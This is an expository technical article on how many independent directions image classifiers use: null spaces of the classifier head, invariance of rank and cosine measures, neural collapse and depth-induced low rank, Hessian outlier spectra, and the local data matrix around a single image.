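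The translation is approximate. According to the supplement to *Make it SING*, the average cosine between translated features and CLIP's own vectors was 0.895, an angle of about 27 degrees. This angle is much larger than most attribute scores, although errors common to both vectors in a pair partly cancel. More complex, nonlinear translators did only slightly better, at about 0.905. The five networks ranked in the same order when Yadid and colleagues replaced CLIP with EVA02, another vision-language model.

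The pictures in the paper are weaker evidence than the scores. An image generator produces them from the translated vectors, and ResNet-50 may not give them the same logits as the original photographs. Yadid and colleagues use them only as illustrations.

A more serious difficulty is that the networks have null spaces of very different sizes. The code in the supplement reads 1,024 features from DinoViT, which guarantees a null space of at least 24 dimensions, compared with at least 1,048 for ResNet-50. At those minimum sizes, a vector in a random direction would have about 2% of its squared length in DinoViT's null space and 51% in ResNet-50's. *Make it SING* also has no procedure for a head with fewer features than classes, such as the 768-feature head of a mid-sized vision transformer. If the columns of such a W are linearly independent, there is no null space, and both scores are zero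 for every image. The five networks avoid this because each has more than 1,000 features.

DinoViT's small attribute scores may therefore be partly due to its small null space. Dividing the image score by the attribute score helps correct for this, as does fixing the image score at 40 degrees, since a small null space should lower both scores. But searching for jellyfish among 24 directions still offers far fewer options than searching among 1,048, so the result doesn't show whether pretraining made DinoViT more resistant.

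### The direction that SING leaves out

SING uses the null space of W rather than that of ΠW. The features in each of its pairs do give equal probabilities, because they give equal logits, but SING leaves out the change in features that raises every logit by the same amount. In the three-class head, SING would find nothing to remove, even though the third feature doesn't affect the probabilities.

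ResNet-50's features vary a lot along this one direction out of the 1,049. Zöngür, Hesse and Roth (2025), in *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, calculate it as p = W†**1**, where W† is the pseudoinverse of W, which gives the shortest change in features that produces a given change in logits. They found that p almost coincides with the singular direction of W that has the smallest non-zero singular value. They also found that p overlaps with many of the high-variance principal directions of the features over ImageNet's training images, most of all with the one of highest variance.

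Training probably explains why W has so little effect along p. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss never changes the average row of W, but most training also uses weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. With no gradient to offset it, weight decay shrinks the average row towards zero. If it reduced the third column of the three-class head from ones to 0.01s, the singular values of W would go from √3, √3 and 1 to √3, 1 and 0.017, and the smallest would correspond to the shared shift. Zöngür and colleagues explain this less specifically, saying that W becomes insensitive to p because the loss doesn't depend on it.

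High variance in the features is therefore a poor guide to what affects the output. Of ResNet-50's 2,048 principal directions, 512 account for 95% of the variance, so the threshold rank of the features is 512. But the principal direction with the most variance overlaps strongly with a direction that has no effect on the probabilities.

Zöngür and colleagues tested the difference on out-of-distribution detection, the task of recognising that an image belongs to none of the training classes. They scored each image by how closely its features matched those of training images within a chosen subspace. They then measured how often the detector ranked a random outside image as stranger than a random ImageNet one, where guessing would give 50%. On images very unlike ImageNet's, the subspace left after removing the 512 high-variance directions gave 71.6%. Forcing p into that subspace raised the result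 to 90.6%, which shows how much a single direction can distort a split based on variance. The null space of W gave 92.2% without containing p, so a detector doesn't need p as such.

### Do all 999 directions matter?

The rank of ΠW counts every direction with any effect, however small. Zöngür and colleagues also looked for directions with only a small effect. They sorted the singular directions of W from strongest to weakest and called the first k decisive and the rest, including the null space, insignificant. They chose the k that made the decisive and insignificant parts of the training images' features most nearly equal in average length.

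At that split, the network's accuracy on ImageNet had already levelled off, as Zöngür and colleagues report in their supplement. The two parts are perpendicular and equally long, so each has half of the squared length. A classifier can therefore lose about half of a typical feature vector's squared length, including some directions outside the null space, with little effect on which class comes first. The researchers don't give the value of k, so their experiment shows that fewer than 999 directions are enough for nearly full accuracy, but not how many are needed. They also measured only accuracy, so the weaker directions could still affect the probabilities of classes that don't come first.

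Dropping the weak directions can even improve the detection of outside images. SCALE, an existing detector, rescales a network's features before computing a score from the logits. On outside images that resemble ImageNet's, its performance was 81.7% when Zöngür and colleagues removed only the null space of W and 84.9% when they removed the whole insignificant part. On very different images, removing the whole insignificant part lowered performance from 96.4% to 93.6%, so the weak directions contain some useful information. SCALE's score is based on the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits, which rises by c when every logit rises by c. A shared shift that softmax cancels can therefore affect other quantities computed from the same logits.

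Earlier evidence that large classifiers have directions to spare came from Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Dependencies Emerging from Learning Massive Categories*. They found that a weighted sum of three or four other logits can often approximate the logit of a class. To find the weights, they minimised the average squared error over images plus a penalty on the size of the weights, which sets most of them to zero. In ResNet-50, for example, the logit for great egrets was approximately

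0.573 × ostrich + 0.363 × blue heron + 0.314 × spoonbill + 0.026 × white stork

with a relative error of 6.8%. In the examples from four individual networks, the error ranged from 6.8% to 29.7%. Some combinations made little sense to a person. A jellyfish logit in the smaller ResNet-18 depended partly on the logit for "spot".

Feng and colleagues replaced the original logit with the approximation and found almost no change in accuracy over all 1,000 classes. This is a weak test because only about one image in 1,000 shows the class in question. Accuracy on images of that class is more informative, and it stayed at 92% for egrets in ResNet-50 but fell from 84% to 72% for jellyfish in ResNet-18.

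Feng and colleagues left the logits in these equations uncentred to avoid adding or removing information about any class, but this makes the equations depend on the shared shift. The four weights for egrets add up to 1.276. If a network added 10 to every logit, the egret logit would rise by 10 and the weighted sum by 12.76. The gap between them would change by 2.76, more than twice the reported average error of 1.06, although every probability would stay the same. An equation describes a relation between probabilities only if its weights add up to one, because moving all its terms to one side then gives a contrast.

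A further experiment by Feng and colleagues avoids this problem. They trained a network on 900 classes, froze it, and learned a matrix that calculated the logits of the other 100 classes as weighted sums of the first 900 logits. All 1,000 logits then had a rank of at most 900, with or without centring, at least 99 below the limit of 999. The ResNet-50 version reached 68.0% accuracy on all 1,000 classes, compared with 68.5% for a network trained normally on all of them. With Swin-T, a transformer-based image classifier, both figures were 71.5%. Classifying ImageNet images this accurately therefore doesn't require all 999 directions, though Feng and colleagues chose the number 900 and did not show that it was the minimum.

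### Changing the coordinates of the features

A property of the classifier's function should be the same for any two networks that give the same probabilities for every image. The rank of ΠW meets this condition, but its effective rank doesn't. For any invertible matrix A, replacing the features h with Ah and W with WA⁻¹ leaves every logit unchanged, since WA⁻¹Ah = Wh. The rank of ΠW also stays the same, because multiplying by an invertible matrix never changes a rank.

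In the three-class head, multiplying the second feature by 10 and dividing its column in W by 10 changes the singular values of ΠW from √3 and 1 to about 1.416 and 0.122. The effective rank drops from 1.93 to 1.32, and the participation ratio from 1.6 to 1.01. A suitable choice of A can produce any positive singular values, including equal ones, which give an effective rank of exactly two. If ΠW has rank 999 in ResNet-50, its effective rank could be anything from just over one to 999 while every probability stays the same.

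Without a further condition on the features and weights, the logits leave the features largely undetermined. In a three-class example from Beggas, the classes' feature vectors start out equally long. Stretching them by a factor of two along one axis and compressing them by the same factor along the other makes one class's vector 3.5 times as long as another's, while the logits stay perfectly symmetric. Training would arguably pick out one set of coordinates if it made the total squared size of the features and weights as small as possible for given logits. Beggas shows that, for one symmetric set of logits, this minimum determines both the class features and the weights up to a rotation, which doesn't affect singular values. But Beggas doesn't claim that ordinary training reaches this minimum, and weight decay acts on the weights without directly penalising the features.

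Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, prove a converse, that if two heads without biases give the same logits for every input, an invertible linear map must connect their features. The theorem assumes that the features span the whole feature space and that the rank of W equals the number of features. Language models can meet the second condition because they have far more possible next tokens than features. ResNet-50 can't, since W would need rank 2,048 and has only 1,000 rows. The null part of its features could change in any way, even nonlinearly, without affecting the logits. Only the part that affects the logits is fixed up to an invertible linear map.

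The choice of coordinates also affects SING. For example, a head with rows (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (−1, −1, 0) has the third axis as its null space, so removing the null part of the feature vector (1, 0, 2) gives (1, 0, 0). If we replace the third feature with the sum of the first and third, W stays the same and the vector becomes (1, 0, 3). Removing its null part now gives (1, 0, 0) in the new coordinates, which is (1, 0, −1) in the old ones. Both results have the same logits as the original vector, but they are different vectors, and CLIP's space could place them at different angles. The head determines which feature vectors have equal logits, but the one SING compares with the original depends on the coordinates.

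Lee and Kondor's version of the theorem for softmax heads also allows adding the same vector to every row of W, which can change the rank of W. Adding (0, 0, −1) to each row of the original three-class head lowers the rank from three to two but leaves ΠW unchanged. For a given set of feature coordinates, the probabilities therefore determine the null space of ΠW, but not the null space of W, on which SING relies.

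The same freedom undermines a common way of measuring how similar two classes are to a network, which is to take the cosine of the angle between their rows of W. Nielsen and Grivas (2026), in *What Cosine Similarity of Label Representations Can and Cannot Tell us*, prove that for any two classes there is another model with the same probabilities for all inputs in which this cosine is 1 or −1. For example, rows 1 and 2 of the three-class head have a cosine of 0.5. Adding (1, −2, −1) to every row turns them into (2, −2, 0) and (1, −1, 0), which have a cosine of 1. Adding (−0.5, −0.5, −1) instead turns them into (0.5, −0.5, 0) and (−0.5, 0.5, 0), which have a cosine of −1. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, had already found that cosines can be arbitrary in some simpler linear models.

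The difference between two rows doesn't change when the same vector is added to both. Nielsen and Grivas show that the cosines between all such differences determine which rankings of the classes a softmax head can produce. The cosines still depend on the coordinates, however. Rescaling the second feature as before raises the cosine between (row 1 − row 2) and (row 1 − row 3) from 0.32 to 0.99 without changing the possible rankings.

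### Measuring the logits instead of the weights

*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato et al., 2025) starts from the principle that a measure of similarity between networks shouldn't change when their probabilities stay the same. By this principle, effective rank shouldn't be computed from the spectrum of W or ΠW, because both spectra can change while the probabilities don't. The spectrum of the centred logits over a set of images satisfies the principle, because each image's probabilities determine its centred logits.

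The covariance matrix of the centred logits is ΠWCWᵀΠ, where C is the covariance matrix of the features over the images. The logit covariance does not depend on the coordinates used for the features, because changing the features from h to Ah changes C to ACAᵀ and W to WA⁻¹, and the factors of A cancel. Adding the same vector to every row of W also has no effect, since Π removes it.

The table compares the measures for the three-class head on images whose first two features vary independently, each with a standard deviation of one in the original coordinates.

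| Change to the head | Cosine of rows 1 and 2 | Rank of W | Rank of ΠW | Effective rank of ΠW | Effective rank of centred logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 3 | 2 | 1.93 | 1.93 |
| Add (0, 0, −1) to every row | 0.00 | 2 | 2 | 1.93 | 1.93 |
| Second feature × 10, its column ÷ 10 | 0.70 | 3 | 2 | 1.32 | 1.93 |

The drawback is that this result, like any spectrum measured over data, depends on the images. If the second feature varies only a tenth as much in another set of images, the effective rank of the centred logits is 1.32, even with the original head and coordinates. Rescaling also gave ΠW an effective rank of 1.32, but here the value reflects a real difference, because the second feature changes the probabilities less across these images.

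The spectrum of the centred logits also determines how much information they give about the features. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) defines the distance between two classifiers as the root mean square difference between their centred logits over a set of inputs. It proves that if this distance is small, a linear map approximately connects the two classifiers' features. The theorem covers heads with m features and more than m classes, and its guarantee depends on the m-th largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix of the centred logits. The guarantee weakens as that eigenvalue approaches zero, because logits that hardly vary along some direction in the data give little information about the corresponding features.

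Centred logits also weight differences between very unlikely classes as heavily as differences between likely ones. For an image of an egret, the contrast between two kinds of lorry counts as much as the contrast between egret and heron, even if both lorries have probabilities below one in a million. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* gives an upper limit on how far two classifiers' logits can differ, based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their probabilities (a standard measure of how much two distributions differ). If no probability is below τ, the squared logit distance is at most 4(log τ)²/τ times this divergence. With 1,000 classes, τ can't exceed 0.001, so the factor is at least about 190,000 and the limit is too loose to be much use in practice.

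## Ten-class networks at the end of training

A ten-class network has at most nine independent contrasts between its logits, and training determines how many of them it uses. Researchers often study this on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, or CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs of animals and vehicles. A network can classify nearly all the training images correctly long before training ends. After that, the loss keeps falling because more confident correct predictions have a lower loss, and the features and weights keep changing.

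### Neural collapse

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) examined this late phase for seven image datasets and three network architectures in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*. They trained 480 networks and kept the one with the lowest test error for each pairing of dataset and architecture. The networks moved towards a pattern that the paper calls neural collapse. The features of all the training images in a class converge to a single point, the class mean. Measured from the average of all the features, the class means become equal in length and separated by equal angles, which are as wide as possible. The rows of the last layer's weight matrix W gradually align with the class means, and the network increasingly chooses the class whose mean is nearest to the image's features.

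Three such means point to the corners of an equilateral triangle, and four to the corners of a regular tetrahedron. With K classes, the cosine of the angle between any two means is −1/(K−1), so ten means are about 96° apart and span nine dimensions.

The logits have the same structure. We can average the centred logits over the images of each class and make each average a column of a K×K matrix. After full collapse, this matrix is a multiple of the centring matrix Π = I − (1/K)**11**ᵀ. For ten classes, each column is a common scale times a vector with 0.9 for the correct class and −0.1 for the other nine.

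Π leaves every zero-sum list unchanged, so K−1 of its singular values equal one and the last is zero. Because the non-zero values are all equal, the effective rank is exactly K−1. A fully collapsed ten-class network therefore uses all nine directions equally, at least on its training images.

### Why depth favours fewer directions

Neural collapse is hard to analyse in a real network, so theorists replace most of the network with a simpler model. *Neural collapse with unconstrained features* (2020) introduced one in which gradient descent adjusts each training image's feature vector directly, as though the earlier layers could place the image anywhere. The model can't process new images, so it can help explain training but not test accuracy. If a single linear layer turns these feature vectors into logits, collapse is the only stable outcome under cross-entropy loss.

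Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, studied a deeper version, with L linear layers after the features:

z = W_L ⋯ W₂W₁h

A product of linear layers is still a linear map, so if the layers are wide enough, adding more changes only which solution gradient descent finds, not which logits the model can produce. Garrod and colleagues used no weight decay, so any effect on the number of directions comes from depth and gradient descent alone.

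The loss in this model approaches zero but never reaches it, because larger logits always make correct predictions more confident. The weights therefore keep growing, and only their direction can converge. Lyu and Li proved earlier that any final direction satisfies the first-order conditions for minimising the total squared size of the weights and features while keeping each example's correct logit at least one above its other logits.

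Garrod and colleagues prove that collapse is no longer the best solution to this problem when L = 2 and there are at least six classes, or when L ≥ 3 and there are at least four classes. It remains a local optimum, so training can end there.

Their proof compares collapse with an arrangement that puts the classes in pairs, with the two classes of each pair at opposite ends of an axis. Ten classes then need only five axes. A known identity gives the cost of each arrangement. If the logit table has singular values σ₁, σ₂, …, the smallest total squared size of the L+1 matrices that produce it (the L layers and the features) is

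(L+1) × (σ₁^(2/(L+1)) + σ₂^(2/(L+1)) + …)

With one image per class, the smallest collapsed table that meets the condition has nine singular values of 1, so the sum in brackets is 9 at every depth. The paired arrangement gives the correct class a logit of 1, its partner −1 and the rest 0, and has five singular values of 2. With one layer, the exponent is 1 and the paired sum is 10, so collapse has the smaller sum. With two layers, the exponent is 2/3 and the paired sum is about 7.9, which is smaller than the sum for collapse. As L grows, the exponent approaches zero and every non-zero singular value contributes about 1. The sum therefore approaches the exact rank, so it is smaller for tables with fewer independent directions.

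Garrod and colleagues explain the same effect by how a chain of matrices passes on norm. The norm here is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared singular values. If a matrix has norm one and r equal singular values, each of them is 1/√r. Multiplying L+1 such matrices, with their directions lined up, raises each singular value to the power L+1, and the product has norm r^(−L/2). Collapse has r = K−1, so for weights of the same size,

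(norm of collapsed logits) / (norm of rank-r logits) = ((K−1)/r)^(−L/2)

For ten classes, a rank of two and four layers, this is 4.5⁻², or about 0.05. The rank-two logits are about 20 times as large.

The directions line up in this way. *The Persistence of Neural Collapse Despite Low-Rank Bias* (2024) proves it for a version of the model with weight decay, at every point where the gradient is zero. In that version, lower-rank solutions also achieve a lower loss than neural collapse, which researchers had attributed to weight decay. The newer theorem shows that depth is enough to cause this without weight decay.

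### Ten classes in a plane

Garrod and colleagues prove that, in the limit of infinitely many layers, the best arrangement of class vectors has only two dimensions, however many classes there are. The vectors point to the corners of a regular polygon. The proof covers only solutions in which all images in a class have the same feature vector, these vectors are equally long, and the logit table is symmetric with no negative eigenvalues.

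Ten classes fit in a plane because a classifier only needs the correct logit to be the largest. Suppose the class vectors have length one and are spaced 36° apart. An image's logit for a class is then the cosine of the angle between that class's vector and the vector of the image's own class. The correct class gets 1, its two neighbours get 0.81, the next pairs get 0.31, −0.31 and −0.81, and the opposite class gets −1. A cosine is largest at an angle of zero, so the correct class always has the largest logit. Each class has a 36° slice of the plane, and a hundred classes could fit in slices of 3.6°.

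The polygon's drawback is a much smaller margin, which is the gap between the correct logit and the largest other logit. Its margin is 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. If we scale both logit tables to a norm of one, the margin is 0.027 for the polygon and 0.333 for collapse, about 12 times as large. With four layers, the polygon's logits are 20 times as large as collapse's for the same size of weights, which more than makes up for the 12-fold difference. With three layers they are only about 9.5 times as large, so collapse keeps the wider margin.

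The table gives the bracketed sum from the cost formula for ten classes. A lower value means smaller weights and features can achieve the same margin.

| Arrangement | Rank | L = 1 | L = 2 | L = 3 | L = 4 | L = 5 | L = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural collapse | 9 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| Five opposite pairs | 5 | 10.0 | 7.9 | 7.1 | 6.6 | 6.3 | 5.7 |
| Regular polygon | 2 | 52.4 | 17.6 | 10.2 | 7.4 | 5.9 | 3.6 |

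Other arrangements may have a lower loss than all three at some depths. The trend is still clear, but it doesn't mean that deeper networks separate classes better. The polygon can reach a lower training loss than collapse because its logits are larger and its predictions more confident, even though its classes are closer together in angle.

The polygon also limits how a network can rank the classes. Wherever an image's features lie in the plane, the second-largest logit belongs to a neighbour of the winning class. If cat and truck are at opposite corners, the network can never rank cat first and truck second. A collapsed network could produce that ranking, because its nine directions allow any ranking of the ten classes.

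The same polygon appears in a network with a single linear layer and only two features, which are too few for collapse. Researchers call the widest-margin arrangements in such narrow networks softmax codes. Garrod and colleagues found that when a four-layer model ended at rank r, its margin closely matched that of a one-layer model with r features. Depth therefore seems to have the same effect as a narrow layer, even when every layer is wide. For finite depths, this finding is experimental and has not been proved. The experiments used a little weight decay early in training to help the models converge.

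### Which arrangement training reaches

Collapse remains a local optimum, so the theorem about the best solution doesn't determine where a particular training run will end. Garrod and colleagues measured where training ended by applying Roy and Vetterli's formula for effective rank to the table of mean logits, so variation among images of the same class doesn't affect the result.

The paper doesn't mention centring the table first. In its model, omitting this step should matter little by the end of training. Gradient descent never changes the average row of the last layer, the source of any shared logit shift, while the other weights grow without limit. The shift's share of the total therefore shrinks towards zero.

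Two solutions with ten classes, three layers and 100 units per layer had effective ranks of 8.9, which is close to full collapse, and 4.3. The number of classes and the architecture therefore do not determine how many directions a trained model uses.

Part of the explanation lies in early training, when the logits are small. Garrod and colleagues analysed special starting weights for which the singular directions stay fixed and only the singular values change. A small singular value a grows at a rate roughly proportional to a^(2L/(L+1)), where L is the number of layers. With three layers, the exponent is 1.5, so a value twice as large as another grows about 2.8 times as fast and pulls further ahead. They call this a "rich-get-richer" effect. With one layer, the exponent is 1, so the ratio between two values would stay the same, except that a weaker effect gradually evens them out. In simulations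 with 16 classes, the final effective rank fell from 15 with one layer to about four in deep models, which is the lowest rank possible for these starting weights.

Width has the opposite effect. For very wide layers with small random weights, Garrod and colleagues prove that the logits first move in the pattern of Π, at equal speed in all K−1 directions. The singular values therefore start out nearly equal, which leaves little inequality for depth to amplify. In simulations with three layers and ten classes, wider models ended with higher effective ranks. Width may be why Papyan and colleagues saw collapse so often. Garrod and colleagues suspect that skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged, also contribute. Most of the networks in the 2020 study had them, and VGG, which lacks them, showed the weakest collapse.

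To test the theory on real images, Garrod and colleagues trained ResNet-20, a small image classifier, on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Their networks ended in one to eight fully connected layers, separated by ReLU functions, which turn negative values into zeros. With one layer, the effective rank of the mean logits was about nine on both datasets. The rank fell as they added layers, more on MNIST than on CIFAR-10, and generally rose when they widened the layers from 50 units to 200. Both trends are encouraging for the theory because they appeared in networks that don't meet its assumptions of linear layers and freely chosen features.

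Across 45 networks trained on MNIST, those with a lower effective rank tended to do worse on new images. We would expect this if low-rank solutions have smaller margins. But the networks also differed in depth and width, either of which could affect test accuracy in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rank. A high effective rank also doesn't by itself indicate a good classifier, since a network with random weights can have one.

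### The curvature of the loss

A network has many more parameters than logits. The ten-class version of ResNet-50 has 23,555,082 parameters and ten logits. Researchers use the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the parameters, to look for the important directions in parameter space. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions, and each eigenvalue measures how sharply the loss curves along its eigenvector. Moving a short distance t from a minimum along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ raises the loss by about λt²/2.

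In trained classifiers, nearly all the eigenvalues lie close to zero, in a group called the bulk, and a few outliers are far larger. Papyan (2020), in *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra*, credits Sagun and colleagues with noticing that the number of outliers often equals the number of classes.

The limit of K−1 contrasts doesn't explain this by itself. Papyan (2019), in *Measurements of Three-Level Hierarchical Structure in the Outliers in the Spectrum*, traces the outliers to one of two parts of the Hessian,

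G = average over images of Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J

where J is the Jacobian of the logits with respect to the parameters. The matrix in the middle is the derivative of softmax, which has rank K−1, so one image contributes at most nine directions in a ten-class network. But J differs from image to image, and 1,000 images could contribute 9,000 different directions. There can be only a few outliers if different images contribute nearly the same directions.

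G is a sum of contributions from vectors, each labeled by an image, its true class, and a class that the network might have chosen instead. Averaging over the images in each true class gives one mean for every pair of classes, and averaging these over the alternative classes gives one mean per true class. Papyan found that by the end of training, the pair means are tightly clustered around their class means, and the class means are far apart. The K class means alone are enough to predict the K largest outliers approximately, without calculating any eigenvectors of the Hessian.

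In *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure*, Papyan tested this explanation by removing each kind of average and checking which part of the spectrum disappeared. With ten classes, the spectrum generally has one very large outlier from the mean over all classes, nine from the differences between class means, and 90 smaller ones from the differences between pair means. The class means produce nine outliers because ten means, measured from their own average, span at most nine dimensions. The bulk comes from variation among individual images.

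### Outliers and the decision boundary

The number of classes doesn't fix the number of outliers, however. In *Unveiling the Hessian's Connection to the Decision Boundary*, Sabanayagam, Behrens and colleagues (2023) first trained a small network on five points on a line, divided into two classes. The network learned a boundary that crossed the line at two points, and the Hessian had two outliers, although two classes have only one contrast between their logits.

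To find out what each outlier represented, Sabanayagam and colleagues calculated the parameter change that would most affect the network's confidence in its current prediction, for inputs all along the line. They then compared this change with the top eigenvectors. Its cosine with the first eigenvector jumped from −1 to 1 near the right-hand crossing, and its cosine with the second did the same near the left-hand crossing. Each eigenvector therefore corresponded to shifting one piece of the boundary.

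Sabanayagam and colleagues trained networks on points in a plane from three classes. Ordinary training gave two outliers, or K−1. When they started from weights that had previously fitted random labels, the network learned a more convoluted boundary and had more outliers. They saw the same increase for images of the digits 0, 1 and 7 from MNIST. K−1 is therefore typical of networks with simple boundaries, and a network with the same classes but a more convoluted boundary can exceed it. They caution that outliers don't always correspond one to one with pieces of the boundary. Their networks had only around 100,000 parameters, so they could calculate the Hessian exactly.

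### When the top nine directions settle

The outliers' eigenvectors can change during training. Earlier researchers had concluded that they soon settle, because the space they span hardly changes from one checkpoint to the next. Liao and Kyrillidis (2026), in *Understanding the Subspace Stabilization of the Hessian and Gradient Covariance Matrix*, point out that this would also happen if the parameters themselves had hardly moved. A small enough learning rate makes any subspace look stable. They therefore divide the change in the subspace by the distance that the parameters have moved:

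instability = √(1 − overlap) / (distance between the two sets of parameters)

The overlap is one if the two subspaces are identical and zero if they are perpendicular. A subspace counts as stable only if its overlap is also high, because a very large move could by itself make the instability small.

Liao and Kyrillidis tried this on three ten-class networks, using the subspaces spanned by the top 5, 9, 10, 15 and 20 eigenvectors. In a two-layer fully connected network trained on MNIST and a two-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, nearly all these subspaces had high overlap between checkpoints, but only the top-nine subspace also had consistently low instability. They suggest that a smaller set of eigenvectors can rotate within the top-nine subspace, and that a larger set includes unstable directions from outside it.

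They also identified the nine-dimensional space without using the Hessian. For each class, they averaged the gradient of the loss over its images, then subtracted the gradient for the whole dataset. The resulting ten vectors again span at most nine dimensions, and in these two networks they almost exactly matched the top nine eigenvectors. Without the subtraction, the ten class gradients could span ten dimensions, but the tenth direction is weak because the gradient for the whole dataset is much smaller than those for single classes. This helps explain why some researchers count K outliers and others K−1.

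The third network was a three-layer convolutional network with batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training. Its top nine directions didn't settle, although their overlap between checkpoints was close to one. The gap between outliers and bulk disappeared, and the class gradients overlapped with the top nine eigenvectors by only about 0.6. Liao and Kyrillidis don't know exactly why this network behaved differently. All three networks had ten classes, so the experiments don't test whether the stable number would change with K.

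### Eight clear outliers in ResNet-50

Vigna and Bontemps (2026), in *Hessian Surgery*, estimated the ten leading eigenvalues for a ResNet-50 that they trained on CIFAR-10, starting from existing ImageNet weights. Rounded, the eigenvalues are:

829, 578, 311, 244, 153, 113, 59, 21, about 0, −1

The paper describes this as consistent with nine outliers, but only eight clearly stand out. It attributes the ninth to the mean over all classes, which it expects to produce a weaker outlier. That doesn't fit the count, because nine class differences and a weak overall mean should give nine clear outliers and a faint tenth. Papyan's general pattern also links the overall mean to the largest outlier, not the smallest.

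The estimate is too noisy to determine whether there is a small ninth outlier eigenvalue. It comes from 128 images and ten steps of the Lanczos algorithm, which approximates extreme eigenvalues without constructing the whole matrix. The largest eigenvalue varied by a factor of about 1.5 between runs, and the space spanned by the top nine eigenvectors was tilted by an average of 24° from an estimate based on 512 images.

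Even the eight clear outliers are very unequal, with a participation ratio of about 4.4 and an effective rank of about 5.4. The number of outliers therefore depends on the measure as well as the network, as it does for logits.

Vigna and Bontemps showed that the top directions affect individual classes. They raised the accuracy for cats from 68.6% to 76.1% and for dogs from 69.0% to 74.9% by moving the parameters along combinations of these directions, while overall accuracy fell slightly, from 84.9% to 84.7%.

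They also argue that almost all the information that distinguishes classes lies in nine of the 23.5 million directions, but the evidence is weak. They chose random directions, removed any component along the top nine, and took 20 steps along what remained. Each class's accuracy stayed within 0.2 percentage points of its starting value. But a random direction in a space this large is already almost perpendicular to any given nine directions, so removing those components barely changes it. The test shows that a typical random direction has little effect over that distance, but it can't rule out other directions that matter.

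Another experiment by Vigna and Bontemps suggests that directions outside the top nine also affect the classes. They trained the adjusted network further while removing the top nine directions from every gradient, and accuracy still fell from 76.1% to 71.0% for cats and from 74.9% to 71.5% for dogs. They attribute the drop to the top directions, which rotate during training but were recalculated only once per pass through the data. Under either explanation, nine fixed directions don't capture everything that affects the classes.

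### Why the two counts agree

Nine Hessian outliers add little evidence that a network uses nine contrasts between its logits, because the two counts have a common cause.

In *Unifying Low Dimensional Spectra in Deep Learning*, Garrod and Keating (2024) prove that collapse produces the outlier eigenvalues in a deep linear model with free features, weight decay and squared-error loss. If the weight decay isn't too strong, the best solution is always collapsed, and the Hessian there for each layer except the last has exactly K² non-zero eigenvalues. Each corresponding eigenvector combines a class mean from the layer's input with a class mean from its output.

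With ten classes, there are 100 of these eigenvalues, in groups of 10 and 90 like those in Papyan's measurements. With K classes, the groups contain K and K(K−1) eigenvalues. These counts in parameter space depend partly on the choice of loss. Squared-error loss, unlike softmax, changes when every output shifts by the same amount, so the class means can fill K dimensions instead of K−1.

In real networks with softmax, the direction counts for logits and gradients come from the same arithmetic. Ten class averages, measured from their common mean, span at most nine dimensions. Any network that responds similarly to images of the same class and differently to images of different classes is likely to show nine directions in both.

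The polygon solution shows more clearly that the Hessian has fewer directions when the logits vary in fewer directions. Its logits vary in only two, and in the linear model each middle layer passes on two-dimensional features that affect the logits in two dimensions. The Hessian for such a layer therefore has at most 2 × 2 = 4 non-zero eigenvalues, compared with as many as 9 × 9 = 81 after collapse under softmax.

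## The neighbourhood of a single image

The number of independent directions around a single image depends on how much its pixel values may change. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, and each image has 3,072 pixel values. For infinitesimal changes, at most nine independent directions affect the probabilities. For changes large enough to alter the predicted class, a search published in November 2026 found 50 perpendicular directions, and it stopped there only because the researchers had set that limit.

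### The local data matrix

Let J be the Jacobian of the logits at one image, with a row for each class and a column for each pixel value. A small change v in the pixels changes the logits by about Jv. The softmax derivative, diag(p) − ppᵀ, then determines how much this affects the probabilities. Putting the two together gives vᵀGv as the size of the effect, where

G = Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J

Grementieri and Fioresi (2021), in *Model-centric Data Manifold*, call G the local data matrix. They define it as the average of ∇log pᵢ(∇log pᵢ)ᵀ over the classes, weighted by pᵢ. The two definitions agree because ∇log pᵢ = Jᵀ(eᵢ − p), where eᵢ has a one for class i and zeros elsewhere, and the weighted average of (eᵢ − p)(eᵢ − p)ᵀ is diag(p) − ppᵀ. For a small change v, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the probabilities before and after the change is about ½vᵀGv. Grementieri and Fioresi omit the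 ½, which doesn't affect the count.

With two classes, G is p₁p₂ggᵀ, where g is the gradient of the contrast z₁ − z₂. Only changes with a component along g affect the probabilities, so G has rank one, or zero if g is zero.

With K classes, G has rank at most K−1 because the softmax derivative has rank K−1, as with one image's contribution to the Hessian. *Cartan moving frames and the data manifolds* (2024) derives the same bound from the fact that the probabilities sum to one. Neither argument depends on the number of pixels.

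| Dataset | Pixel values | Classes | Highest possible rank of G | Smallest possible null space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 10 | 9 | 775 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 10 | 9 | 3,063 |
| CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | 100 | 99 | 2,973 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 1,000 | 999 | 149,529 |

Grementieri and Fioresi list the bounds for these datasets as 10, 10, 100 and 1,000, but their proof shows that the rank must be lower than the number of classes.

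### Moving along and across a leaf

A ReLU network divides the space of possible images into regions. Within each region the logits are linear functions of the pixels, so J is constant. A ten-class network normally has the same nine effective directions throughout a region, and moving in the null space doesn't change the probabilities until the image reaches the region's edge. The nine directions through an image form a flat nine-dimensional slice of the region, called a leaf. Grementieri and Fioresi use Frobenius's more general theorem about when directions fit together into surfaces to prove that leaves exist.

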